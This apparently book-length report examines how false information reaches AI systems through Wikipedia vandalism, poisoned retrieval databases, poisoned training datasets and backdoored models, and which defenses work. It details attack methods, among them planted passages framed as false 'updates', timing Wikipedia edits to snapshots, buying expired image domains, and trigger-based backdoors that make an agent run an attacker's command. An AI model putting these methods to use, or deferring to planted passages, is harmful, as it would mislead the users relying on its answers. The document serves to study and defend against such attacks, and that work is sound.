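Most studies measure vandalism by counting *reverts*, edits that undo an earlier edit. *WPTokens* (2026), a dataset covering French Wikipedia from 2001 to April 2026, contains about 153.6 million revisions, of which editors reverted 5.3 percent. Editors also revert honest mistakes and edits they disagree with, so the share of vandalism among those reverts is unknown. The count also leaves out some vandalism, either because nobody notices it or because a later rewrite removes it without counting as a revert.

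The Wikimedia Foundation says volunteers deal with most vandalism within ten minutes. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) measured how long reverts took on English Wikipedia between January 2021 and June 2022. The researchers assumed that each revert undid the edit just before it, which tends to understate the times. Even so, about 35 percent of reverts took more than 30 minutes, and about 32 percent took more than an hour. These figures are compatible with the Foundation's statement, because the study covered every kind of revert and "most" allows for a large minority. The false report of Altman's death lasted 42 minutes, which by this measure is longer than about two-thirds of reverts took.

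Careful hoaxes can last far longer than crude vandalism. *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (2023) summarizes research which found that 1 percent of known hoaxes went undetected for more than a year, and that the longer a hoax survived, the more likely it was to keep surviving. One invented article lasted a decade before editors deleted it in 2015. A filter that looks for signs of vandalism might not catch a false statement written in the style of an ordinary article.

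The figures for Wikidata are less complete. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* examined about 4.8 million revisions over 24 months and found that editors reverted 19 percent of changes to English labels and descriptions, compared with 3.7 percent for Swedish. Revisions that only added information had the lowest revert rate, and those that combined several kinds of change had the highest. These rates may not hold for the whole site. *Building automated vandalism detection tools for Wikidata* (2017) reports that people were already making about 80,000 edits a day in February 2016, which would amount to more than 58 million over 24 months. A revert rate also doesn't show how long bad entries stayed up, which matters most to a system that copies them.

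### How volunteers govern the two sites

The Wikimedia Foundation runs the servers and speaks for the projects, but volunteers write the content and do most of the policing. On Wikipedia, a program called ClueBot NG scans every edit and often reverses obvious vandalism within seconds. Volunteers patrol the list of recent changes and keep watchlists of articles they care about. Administrators, who are experienced volunteers, can block accounts and restrict who may edit a page.

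After the vandalism of August 12, administrators placed Altman's article under *semi-protection*, which lets only users whose accounts are at least four days old and have made at least 10 edits change the page. This keeps out most casual vandals, but not someone who has stolen an established account. Two of the three accounts that changed Trump's picture in 2018 appear to have been stolen, and administrators responded with full protection, which lets only administrators edit. A milder option, pending changes, holds edits by new or anonymous users for review before ordinary readers see them.

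Protection is usually temporary and often follows a request. *Protection from Evil and Good* (2023) studied protection requests on English Wikipedia from October 2012 onward and found that administrators granted 65.7 percent and declined 20.2 percent. Most protections lasted a week. Permanently protecting every prominent biography would prevent more vandalism, but it would also keep newcomers from adding corrections or news of a real death.

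Wikipedia's sourcing rules are strictest for living people. Editors must remove unsourced and contentious claims about a living person without waiting for a discussion. Software flagged the first edit to Altman's biography as a possible unsourced addition, according to onyxdigital. The flag did not block the edit, so a person still had to act on it.

Wikidata has its own patrollers, but in 2016 it received 80,000 human edits a day and another 200,000 from automated programs. No plausible number of volunteers could read them all, so researchers have built classifiers that pick out the edits most likely to be harmful.

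These rules don't bind companies that copy the content. A volunteer can remove a false date from Wikipedia but can't make Google or Apple do the same. Google adopts corrections, but it decides whether and when to do so. It also supports Wikipedia's patrols with data from its own detection systems. A fabricated biography of the journalist John Seigenthaler was on Wikipedia from May to September 2005, and copies stayed on Answers.com and Reference.com for three more weeks.

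### Whether Wikipedia's model worked

The Wikimedia Foundation regarded August 12 as a success, saying that volunteers had reversed the false edits within 1 to 43 minutes and that the episode showed their model working in real time. Kolbe and colleagues, in Wikipedia's community newspaper, the *Signpost*, wished the press would also cover all the correct information on the site.

onyxdigital accepts that Wikipedia's system worked and replies that its corrections stop at Wikipedia. Wikipedia's public log shows when an error went up and when it came down, but Google publishes no such log for its panels. The blog's author had a use for Wikipedia's log as well. News reports said that vandals had targeted a second AI executive's biography on August 13, so the author read six months of edits to that article, found no false death in them, and withdrew the claim from a draft. Nobody outside Google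 could check a panel in the same way.

The foundation's verdict is a little generous even as a judgment of Wikipedia alone. The foundation says volunteers deal with most vandalism within ten minutes, but the first edit lasted four times that long, even though software had flagged it and it was in the biography of one of the best-known people in technology. Volunteers did better with the repeat attempts, which they removed within a few minutes each. But Google's failure was larger, because a correct article had been available to copy for at least two hours and the company apparently kept displaying the old version.

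Copying also removes the context that might make a reader doubt a claim. Magnus Pharao Hansen, a researcher and longtime Wikipedia editor, told Poynter that people are skeptical on Wikipedia, where they can see that a statement has no source, but less alert when the same statement appears elsewhere. Several researchers interviewed for that article expected the larger audience to make Wikipedia a more attractive target. Wikimedia said in 2018 that it had seen no rise in vandalism, but that it had no data that could reveal an intent to manipulate other platforms.

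Altman's fame helped get the panel fixed quickly. Users noticed the date within hours, and Google replied publicly the same day. A lesser-known person would have to notice and report the error, perhaps with documents, since Google says it may remove information that is "demonstrably false". In the European Union, people have a legal right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. South African law has a similar provision, but onyxdigital found no decision there applying it to a search engine's results.

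## Experiments that poison retrieval databases

The vandal who changed Sam Altman's biography apparently needed only one edit, because Google's software was already copying that article. Misleading a RAG system is harder. The system may search millions of passages, so the false one has to rank near the top, and the language model then has to base its answer on that passage rather than the others retrieved. Since 2024, researchers have measured how often this works by adding false passages to their own copies of public databases. The attacks succeeded about 90% of the time or more in the best-known experiments, but they succeed less often when conditions are less favorable to the attacker.

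### The two conditions

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) set out the problem in a form that most later work has adopted. An attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, such as "Who runs OpenAI?" and "Tim Cook". The attacker can add a few passages to the database but can't read the rest of it or query the language model.

Call the question Q, the attacker's answer R, the original database D and the set of added passages Γ. The *retriever*, which is the search component, returns the k passages closest to the question, written E(Q; D ∪ Γ). In most of the tests k was five. A planted passage P then has to meet two conditions:

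Retrieval condition: P ∈ E(Q; D ∪ Γ)

Generation condition: LLM(Q; P) = R

The first means that P is among the passages the retriever returns. The second means that the model answers R when P is the only passage in its prompt. In practice the model will usually see other passages too, but the researchers reasoned that a text which produces the wrong answer alone is more likely to produce it in company. Over M questions, the attack success rate is

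(1/M) × (number of questions i for which LLM(Qᵢ; E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ).

The Cornell attack on research agents had to clear the same two hurdles.

The conditions can conflict. A passage that only repeats the question matches it very well but contains no answer, while a convincing false article may match the question less well than genuine articles. Zou and colleagues therefore built each passage from two parts, one to match the question and one to assert the false answer. GPT-4 wrote the second part, usually in one to three attempts. An attacker with the retriever's parameters could tune the first part to that retriever (the *white-box* setting), but a simpler method that needed no knowledge of the retriever (the *black-box* setting) worked about as well.

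The researchers also tested the matching text and the false claim separately. On one set of questions, passages with only the matching text always reached the model but produced the wrong answer for only 3 percent of questions. Passages with only the false claim succeeded on 69 percent, because the retriever returned fewer than half of them. Passages with both succeeded on 97 percent. On another set, the false claim alone succeeded on every question, so a false passage may not need matching text to succeed.

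### Five passages among millions

The main experiment used three standard sets of questions, each with its own database. For each of 100 questions per set, the researchers added five passages. They tried eight language models, including GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. These are the black-box results:

| Question set | Origin of the database | Genuine passages | Success rate across models |
|---|---|---|---|
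| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 2,681,468 | 88–97% |
| HotpotQA | Wikipedia | 5,233,329 | 93–99% |
| MS-MARCO | Web pages from Bing | 8,841,823 | 89–96% |

The database held 2.7 million passages, but its size gave little protection against five poisoned ones. A retriever returns the closest matches no matter how many poor matches the database contains. When Zou and colleagues repeated the attack on a 2018 copy of English Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages, it succeeded on 94 to 100 percent of the questions.

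The number of false passages in the prompt mattered much more. With five planted and five retrieved, the false ones usually filled the prompt and left the model no genuine passage for comparison. The researchers therefore also varied the mixture:

| False passages among the five retrieved | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
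| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

So the headline rate mostly reflects cases where the model was given only false passages. The rate in the first row is closer to what a single vandal could achieve, and it is still high, since the model answered incorrectly about half the time even when it was also given four genuine passages.

An operator would have trouble noticing the attack, because a routine quality test would not have revealed it. The system retrieved the black-box passages for 0.3 percent of 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, and they changed none of the answers.

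Some of the successes were doubtful because the scoring software counted any answer that contained the attacker's chosen words. In one case, GPT-4 had written a false passage about an alternate universe in which John Williams composed *The Phantom of the Opera*. The tested model's answer mentioned this but added that Andrew Lloyd Webber composed it in reality, and the software still counted the attack as a success. When people judged the answers on Natural Questions, the attack's success rate fell slightly, from 97 to 92 percent against GPT-4 and from 92 to 87 percent against GPT-3.5.

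### One passage against several

Planting five passages per question takes more work than planting one and makes discovery more likely. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) limited the attacker to one. They first had a language model count how many of the top five passages for each of 50 ordinary questions supported the correct answer. For most questions, fewer than three did. A single false passage may therefore have to outweigh only one or two passages that support the correct answer, because the others are on the right subject but don't answer the question.

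The CorruptRAG attack assumes that the attacker knows the correct answer, which anyone can usually get by asking the system beforehand. The planted passage presents that answer as outdated and the false one as current. Genuine passages would normally contradict the false answer, but the planted passage makes them look outdated.

CorruptRAG succeeded on 84 to 98 percent of questions from the same three sets, using four OpenAI models. PoisonedRAG, limited to one passage, succeeded on 48 to 83 percent. Retrieving 30 passages instead of five made little difference to CorruptRAG's success rate. In a second version, a language model rewrote the planted text as more natural prose so that it might also affect related questions. This version succeeded about as often as the first.

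*One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced AuthChain, an attack that also uses a single document. It targets questions that require several linked facts, where a false answer has to fit each step. The document presents a chain of apparent evidence and attributes it to an authority, to outweigh both the genuine documents and what the model learned in training. In tests on six models, mainly with public sources such as Wikipedia, AuthChain had higher success rates than earlier attacks.

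*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined the two ideas. Its planted passage acknowledges the old answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and lists institutions that supposedly accept the new one. The attacker needs to know the question but nothing about the retriever or the model under attack. A separate model supplies the presumed correct answer, writes the passage, and checks whether the passage alone produces the false answer.

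| Attack | Passages per question | What the attacker knows | Models | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG (black-box) | 5 | The question | Eight, including GPT-4 | 88–99% |
| CorruptRAG | 1 | The question and the correct answer | Four OpenAI models | 84–98% |
| AuthChain, as rerun by Lu and colleagues | 1 | The question | Four small open models | 53–83% |
| ToxicRAG | 1 | The question and a presumed correct answer | The same four small models | 61–91% |

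The rows are not a ranking, because the models, databases and scoring differed.

### Why a false update is persuasive

In the PoisonedRAG tests, the prompt included instructions for the model to answer from the retrieved passages and to say it did not know if they contained no answer. It included no instruction to judge whether a passage was true.

A retrieved passage may name a different chief executive from the one the model learned in training. The company could have changed leaders, or the passage could be false. CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG exploit this ambiguity by making false information look like the updates the database is meant to provide.

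ToxicRAG also gives a reason for the change. In one example, the false account states that earlier cast lists named Greg Wise as Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*, but that newly catalogued contracts corrected the record to Hugh Grant. A model that reads this alongside a genuine cast list can reconcile the two by treating the cast list as outdated. One possible check is to be more suspicious of a supposed update to a fact that should not change, such as the cast of a 1995 film, than to one that can change at any time, such as who runs a company.

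This explanation is plausible but unproven. Lu and colleagues caution that their results don't show why a model chose one claim over another, and asking for 25 invented authorities instead of five made little difference.

### Whether a graph helps

Some RAG systems turn their documents into a knowledge graph before anyone asks a question. This approach, often called GraphRAG after a Microsoft framework, helps with questions that require several steps, such as where a company's founder went to school.

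A graph does weaken ordinary poisoning. *KEPo* (2026) explains that the facts in a typical planted passage have no links to the rest of the graph, so the system ranks them low. An attacker can get around this by inventing a history that leads from genuine facts to the false one, which connects it to the existing graph. This is the same technique as the false update, and in the paper's tests it also beat conventional attacks when used on systems without a graph.

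Once the false claim has those links, it can spread through the graph. *GraphRAG under Fire* (2025) calls this a paradox, because the structure that weakens older attacks also lets an attacker target many questions with one text. For example, a false link placing a company's headquarters in another country could distort answers about its taxes, regulator and employment protections. In a plain text database, an attacker would more likely need a separate passage for each question.

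Attackers can also interfere with how the software builds the graph. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) describes one attack that steered chosen answers with more than 93 percent success. A second attack aimed to break the graph into fragments rather than plant a particular lie. It changed less than 0.05 percent of the text and cut the share of correct answers from 95 to 50 percent. Both attacks make small edits to existing source text, which anyone can do on an open wiki, but an attacker who can only add new pages may not be able to.

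A graph therefore gives some protection against an attacker who ignores it, but an attacker who plans for it can exploit it. These experiments used graphs that software extracts from prose, and the results may not hold for Data Commons, whose entries come from agencies' tables, or for Wikidata, where a vandal can edit entries directly.

### Filters and what they cost

The simplest defenses look for odd text, for example by measuring how predictable a passage's wording is. But language models write fluent prose, and the scores of false and genuine passages overlapped. Removing exact duplicates had no effect on PoisonedRAG, because each planted passage was worded differently. When the question was reworded before the search, attacks still succeeded 79 to 93 percent of the time. Systems that checked each passage for relevance did only a little better, with attacks succeeding 73 to 87 percent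 of the time, because a false passage can still be relevant.

Retrieving more passages helps if most of the extra ones are genuine. With 50 passages instead of five, PoisonedRAG's success rate on HotpotQA fell to 41 percent, but the model had to process ten times as many passages. On Natural Questions, a stronger version of this defense cut the success rate of PoisonedRAG with a single planted passage from 69 to 14 percent, but cut CorruptRAG's only from 97 to 80 percent. Extra copies of the right answer help little when the planted passage describes that answer as outdated. Zhang and colleagues, who designed CorruptRAG, also tested a language model as a detector. It caught 95 percent of passages that contained explicit instructions to the model, but only 10 percent of CorruptRAG's passages, which contain only false statements of fact.

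Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, proposed a filter that sits between the retriever and the model and can make three checks:

1. A second embedding model groups the retrieved passages by similarity, and the filter keeps the largest group.
2. The filter drops any passage whose opening closely repeats the question.
3. A language model answers the question from memory, and the filter drops passages that strongly contradict that answer, unless they give evidence of a genuine update.

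By default, the third check runs only when the first two disagree. With 50 passages retrieved and five of them planted, the filter cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 67 to 3 percent on Natural Questions, from 87 to 14 percent on HotpotQA and from 64 to 4 percent on MS-MARCO. It added about 12 milliseconds per question. The main drawback was that accuracy on HotpotQA stayed 16 points below its level without an attack, because the filter also removed legitimate passages needed to answer the multi-step questions.

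Attackers who know about the filter can evade its second check almost every time by rewording the part of their text that matches the question. Running the third check every time cut these attackers' success rate on Natural Questions from 32 to 15 percent, but it added 16 to 19 seconds per question, which is too slow for most chatbots. The experiments did not include attackers who also know which embedding model the filter uses.

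The exception in the filter's third check is a likely weak point because ToxicRAG's passages are written to look like genuine updates. The filter's published tests used passages like PoisonedRAG's. Removing the exception would make the filter reject real news.

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents another detector, TRACE, which measures which words in each passage most influence the model and raises an alarm when the same words recur across several passages. Set for maximum sensitivity, TRACE usually detected more than 90 percent of PoisonedRAG attacks and took between one and nine seconds per question. It often revealed the attacker's chosen answer too. However, it needs access to the model's internal calculations, which companies that rent a closed model do not have. It is also poorly suited to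 single-document attacks, because the same words need not recur across passages.

False alarms are a bigger obstacle. In a more balanced setting, TRACE caught about 88 percent of attacks but also flagged 13 percent of harmless questions. If one question in 1,000 were targeted, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. In a small test with 17 sets of honest passages that agreed with each other, the false-alarm rate rose to 39 percent. Agreement between sources is normally a reason to trust an answer, so a detector that flags it will tend to raise false alarms on well-documented facts. Defenses that take a vote across passages have the opposite weakness, because they rely on most passages being honest.

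All these filters act after the false passage is in the database, and each operator has to run its own. A curator who rejected the passage would protect every system that uses the database, but researchers have given this stage little attention. Xu and colleagues reviewed 135 studies and counted 42 attacks that mainly plant false material before retrieval and only four defenses that mainly protect the database.

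### From the laboratory to working systems

The published success rates depend heavily on the test. Lu and colleagues reran CorruptRAG on their four small models and got success rates of 28 to 77 percent, compared with 84 to 98 percent in the original study. The databases, scoring method and models all differed, so the cause of the gap is unclear. PoisonedRAG's results on HotpotQA also vary. With 50 passages retrieved, it succeeded on 41 percent of questions in the original study, which used PaLM 2, and on 87 percent in the TRIS study, which used GPT-3.5.

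ToxicRAG's own figures need particular caution. For Natural Questions, it indexed only 115 to 127 genuine passages beside 100 planted ones, instead of the full 2.7 million. Nearly half of the retrieved passages were therefore false, including many written for other questions. For MS-MARCO, it indexed 9,139 genuine passages, and the attack succeeded less often, at 61 to 63 percent. Planted passages reached the model for only 66 percent of the MS-MARCO questions, so the attack seems to have failed mostly at retrieval, with the model adopting the false answer almost every time it received a planted passage.

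The samples are also small. A rate of 62 percent, measured once on 100 questions, has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. ToxicRAG's lead over the best earlier attack was 0 to 11 points, mostly within that margin. Two of the study's tests on Natural Questions, apparently with the same model and settings, gave rates of 88 and 71 percent.

The attacks' success rates also fell in tests closer to real use. Against an agent that could reason and search several times before answering, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 52 to 72 percent of questions, even with five planted passages for each. The Cornell attack on research agents, which altered one page per topic, succeeded even less often. These rates are well below 90 percent but would be alarming for a medical or financial service.

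Stronger models may resist poisoning better, though the evidence is limited. In five of six tests, CorruptRAG succeeded less often against GPT-4o than against the other three OpenAI models, but the rate never fell below 84 percent. None of these experiments used the leading models of late 2026, which can reason for longer and may check a surprising claim with another search. That check would help only if the second search reached a source the attacker had not poisoned.

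Most of the experiments assume that the attacker knows the question in advance. This limits attackers less than it seems to, because PoisonedRAG mostly still worked when questions were reworded, and many people ask the same things about a famous person or company. Xu and colleagues surveyed 64 attacks, 31 of which avoid the assumption by targeting unknown future questions or trying to extract unknown records. Only 2 of the 56 defenses in the survey address such broad targets. The experiments also concentrate on questions with short factual answers, so they provide less evidence about requests for advice or analysis.

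The largest assumption is that the attacker can add text to the database. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's documents, and Lu and colleagues do not study access. On Wikipedia, volunteer editors would have to leave a planted passage in place until the RAG system next copied the article. Outsiders may be unable to add text to a company's internal files or a government database, although an employee still could. *One Shot Dominance* leaves databases with strict content checks or tight access controls to future research. The experiments on Wikipedia text added passages to private copies, so they did not mislead real readers, but they also did not measure how long the passages would have lasted on the live site.

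## Widely copied training datasets

False text is harder to correct in a training dataset than in a retrieval database, because models keep what they learned from it until developers retrain them. It can also spread, since developers often build new datasets from old ones.

Much of the text used to train language models comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages collected by software that visits sites and saves what it finds. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplies 97 percent of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training dataset, and all of those in two others, DCLM and FineWeb. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067 percent of Dolma 3's documents, but it supplied over 75 percent of the words used to train BERT, an influential early language model from Google.

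Image datasets overlap in the same way. LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion captioned images, also drew on Common Crawl, according to LAION (2023), the German nonprofit that made it. Other collections, such as LAION-Aesthetics, consist almost entirely of images from the English-language part of LAION-5B.

### Buying expired web addresses

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* described two ways for an outsider to get false material into such datasets without breaking into anything. The first, *split-view poisoning*, exploits the way curators publish large image collections. Hosting hundreds of terabytes of pictures is expensive and raises copyright and privacy problems, so the curator publishes only a list of web addresses with captions. The attack then works like this:

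1. The curator records the address of an image and its caption.
2. The website's owner stops paying for the domain name, and it expires.
3. An attacker buys the name and puts a different image at the same address.
4. A developer downloads the dataset and gets the attacker's image with the original caption.

The researchers priced the expired domains in ten datasets. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 408 million images. A budget of $1,000 would have bought control of between 0.02 and 0.79 percent of each dataset. Older datasets were more exposed. Expired domains hosted 0.7 percent of the images in LAION-400M, released in 2021, and 6.5 percent of those in PubFig, a collection of faces from 2010. But COYO-700M, which took nearly a year to compile, was already vulnerable on the day of its release, when $1,000 would have bought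 control of 0.1 percent of it.

An attacker who buys a domain can affect only developers who download the dataset afterwards. To count such downloads, the researchers bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests, returning an error message instead of a picture. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned.

The researchers also tested the effect on a model trained on a private copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten pictures, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025 percent of the dataset, with that picture and kept the original captions. The trained model gave six of the ten pictures the wrong label the researchers had chosen. In a second test, a filter for sexual content wrongly flagged nine of ten harmless pictures.

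The researchers checked two of the datasets for signs that someone had already used the attack and found none. The closest match was a domain whose new owner, a speculator, answered every image request with an advertisement.

### Timing an edit to Wikipedia's snapshot

The second attack, *frontrunning*, requires control of a page for only a few minutes. Wikipedia bars crawlers from scraping the live site and instead publishes periodic copies of the whole encyclopedia, called snapshots. At the time of the study, English Wikipedia made them on the 1st and 20th of each month. Software went through the articles in order of ID number, which took nearly a day.

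Volunteers will probably undo a vandal's edit before the next snapshot if the vandal makes it at a random time. A vandal who edits an article just before the software reaches it has much better odds, and the snapshot keeps the false text even if a volunteer removes it from the live page minutes later. The timing is easy to estimate because the software works at a steady pace:

expected copying time = start of this snapshot + (article's copying time in the last snapshot − start of the last snapshot)

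This estimate was usually right to within about 30 minutes. The researchers calculated from its accuracy and the speed at which volunteers revert edits that at least 6.5 percent of well-timed edits would end up in the English snapshot. For other languages the figure ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 percent, with a median of 8.2, partly because smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy and so are more predictable.

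These are calculations, because the researchers made no edits themselves. The figure makes more sense as a success rate of about one in 15 for a single attempt, and an attacker interested in one article could try again at the next snapshot. The researchers describe it as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could poison, but Wikipedia would probably block anyone who tried to edit every article.

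### What the curators changed

For image lists, the researchers proposed that curators publish a *hash* of each image, a short fingerprint computed from the file. The downloading software can then discard any image whose hash has changed. Six datasets, including LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B, added hashes after the researchers contacted their maintainers. The researchers also added an optional check to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests they had logged.

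The check also rejects harmless images, because websites often resize or recompress their pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in the CC-3M dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who required a match would lose 1.8 million usable images to prevent an attack that nobody had yet seen. LAION made its hashes optional for this reason, and three large datasets released after the paper had none.

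For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying the articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day and applying any corrections trusted volunteers made in the meantime. They estimated that a one-day wait would catch 90 percent of bad edits, compared with 50 percent for a five-minute wait. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the vulnerability, but the paper mentions no change to the snapshots.

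Common Crawl is harder to protect, because it has no trusted original to compare a page with and no volunteers who check its content. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment posted under a web page would end up in a training dataset. They found comments on 3.4 percent of 181,857 archived pages and replaced them with their own text in private copies. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9 percent of the planted comments. Filters for junk, language and quality then passed 5.5 percent of the pages that remained:

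0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 percent of pages

This is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, although the comparison assumes that an attacker comments on every page with a comment section. To get 250 planted documents into the dataset, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, of which about 6,500 would have comments. The same method ruled out online advertisements as a route, because the crawler does not save their text.

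### A hidden trigger from 250 documents

The number 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), an October study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. The study tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters.

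The poisoned documents created a *backdoor*, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Each began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and several hundred random word fragments. A model that had learned the pattern wrote normally until the trigger appeared in its input, then produced gibberish.

The backdoor failed in every model with 100 poisoned documents and worked in every model with 250, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for a 13-billion-parameter one. Larger models may learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution. If so, attackers gain more places to plant text as a dataset grows, without needing to plant more of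 it.

The finding that a constant number of poisoned examples is enough has limits. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) studied fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts a finished model to a task. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the planted behavior peaked at 42 to 62 percent however many clean examples the researchers added, up to 400,000. Extra clean data did weaken the effect when there were only 500 poisoned examples. The minimum number also seemed to depend on how many examples the model processed at a time, so 250 poisoned examples is unlikely to be a universal threshold.

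Gibberish is also a fairly harmless result. It could make a model useless for reading pages that contain the trigger, but a user would notice at once. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it without training the models further. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that produce unsafe code or bypass safety rules. Souly and colleagues did make a model comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, but only by poisoning its fine-tuning data, which outsiders usually cannot reach through the public web.

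The study also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive *post-training*, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Souly and colleagues did take a model with a different backdoor, which made it switch from English to German, and continue the first stage of training on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned text.

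### Whether later training removes the poison

Two studies from 2026 tested poisoned models after post-training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more dangerous backdoor in models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, which made an agent that operates a computer's command line write a command chosen by the attacker. They poisoned 0.1 percent of the training text, or about 500,000 documents, and then put the models through three further stages of clean training.

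The backdoor survived. The largest model wrote the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 percent of test requests when the trigger was a kind of file path that could occur naturally in a user's request, and on 10.5 percent when it was a rare string of characters. Ordinary tests of the models' abilities did not reveal the backdoor.

Smaller amounts of poison had little effect. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the rate was 1.4 percent in a single training run. It was only 0.8 percent with 50,000 documents, so differences this small are probably noise. A rate of 1 percent could still matter for an agent with many users, but these results do not support the idea that 250 documents can make an agent reliably do something harmful.

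Graf and colleagues instead tried to plant an opinion, training models to prefer one company to a competitor, such as Boeing to Airbus. After post-training on clean data, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 percent of the bias, and one with 709 million kept less than 15 percent. Hu and colleagues found the opposite. Their attack's success rate rose from 13 percent in their smallest model to 93 percent in their largest. The two teams planted different behaviors and measured them differently, so both results may be right. Neither result is strong evidence about commercial models, which are far larger.

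Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish triggers but preserved about two-thirds of false claims. Rewriting would probably protect a developer from the 250-document attack as Souly and colleagues ran it, but would be less effective against a plausible article with a wrong fact.

### Medical misinformation and a graph to catch it

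In an experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber and colleagues had a language model write false medical articles and inserted them into The Pile, a popular open training dataset that includes medical papers from PubMed. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that replacing 0.001 percent of the training text with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation increased harmful content from the trained model by 4.8 percent.

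That increase is modest, but it needed no trigger, so any patient or doctor could have encountered it. Standard medical benchmarks did not reveal the damage, according to NYU Langone, the hospital system where members of the team work. A developer who relied on those tests could have released the model without knowing it was damaged.

The team's remedy was to check the model's answers against a knowledge graph of biomedical relationships, such as which drugs treat which diseases. The software can flag any answer containing a relationship that the graph does not support. The graph is a single authoritative source that protects users from errors in a much larger, unchecked one. It can also be corrected without retraining the model.

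The graph's own mistakes would then affect every answer the software checks against it. A missing link would cause the software to flag a true statement, perhaps about a new treatment. A false link would be worse, because the software would approve a false statement.

An attacker may be able to create a false link between a drug and a disease with one fake paper. *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, by Yang, Xu and colleagues, tested this on a graph that software had built from the abstracts of 3.8 million medical papers. One program reads each abstract and adds a link when the text relates a drug to a disease. Another uses all the links to rank drugs by their relevance to each disease. The researchers had a language model write one fake abstract promoting a drug and added it to the collection. In 71.3 percent of the cases tested, this moved the drug from the top 1,000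 for a disease into the top ten.

Graphs were harder to poison if they were larger or if they were built from peer-reviewed papers rather than preprints, which authors post before review. Rare and new drugs were the easiest to promote, presumably because few genuine papers mention them. A strict filter for suspicious links reduced the effect of the poisoning, but 78.2 percent of the fake papers got past a detector based on GPT-4.

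The results from Yang and colleagues suggest that the defense used by Alber's team depends on where the graph comes from. If developers train a model on the same papers that software used to build the graph, one fake paper could introduce the same error into both, and the check would confirm the model's mistake. A graph whose links specialists review by hand would be safer but slower to include new findings. Yang and colleagues measured drug rankings rather than the screening of a chatbot's answers, so their results don't show that the defense would fail.

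### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

The best-known failure of a shared training dataset, which involved no attacker, became public on December 19, 2023, when David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024) reports more than 3,000 suspected instances, 1,008 of which Thiel confirmed as known or likely abuse material. The confirmed instances made up 0.000017 percent of the dataset, but LAION's filters had missed them, and possessing such images is a crime in many countries.

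LAION withdrew the dataset the same day and urged everyone with a copy to delete it or remove the links. LAION (2024) complained that it had learned of the findings from the press, a day before the report came out, although Stanford had known of them for weeks or months. It also argued that the episode showed the value of open datasets, since outsiders can inspect them. LAION has an interest in that view, but Thiel could not have searched a company's private dataset in the same way.

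To clean the list, LAION obtained about 16 million hashes of known abuse images and links from two child-protection organizations, the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and more from Thiel. It compared them with hashes of its own images, which it had computed in early 2023 as a safeguard against swapped images because of the research on expired domains. This allowed LAION to find illegal images without opening any. It removed 2,236 links, many of them probably dead, and released the corrected list as Re-LAION-5B on August 30, 2024. The method can find only material that the organizations already know about.

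LAION also offered labs a way to repair old copies by comparing them with the new list and deleting anything missing from it. LAION had removed tens of millions of other links at the same time, most of them because software had rated the images as likely to be explicit, so the comparison would not reveal which few thousand had led to abuse material. But each lab had to do this for itself, and eight months after the withdrawal LAION was still urging labs to stop using the old version.

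A trained model has no such list to compare and no entries to delete. During training, each image slightly changes a very large number of parameters, and later images change the same parameters again, so nobody can look up what one image contributed and subtract it. Further training on clean images may weaken what the model learned from bad ones, but the backdoor experiments show that this is unreliable. The only sure method is to train a new model on the corrected dataset, which costs about as much as training the first one.

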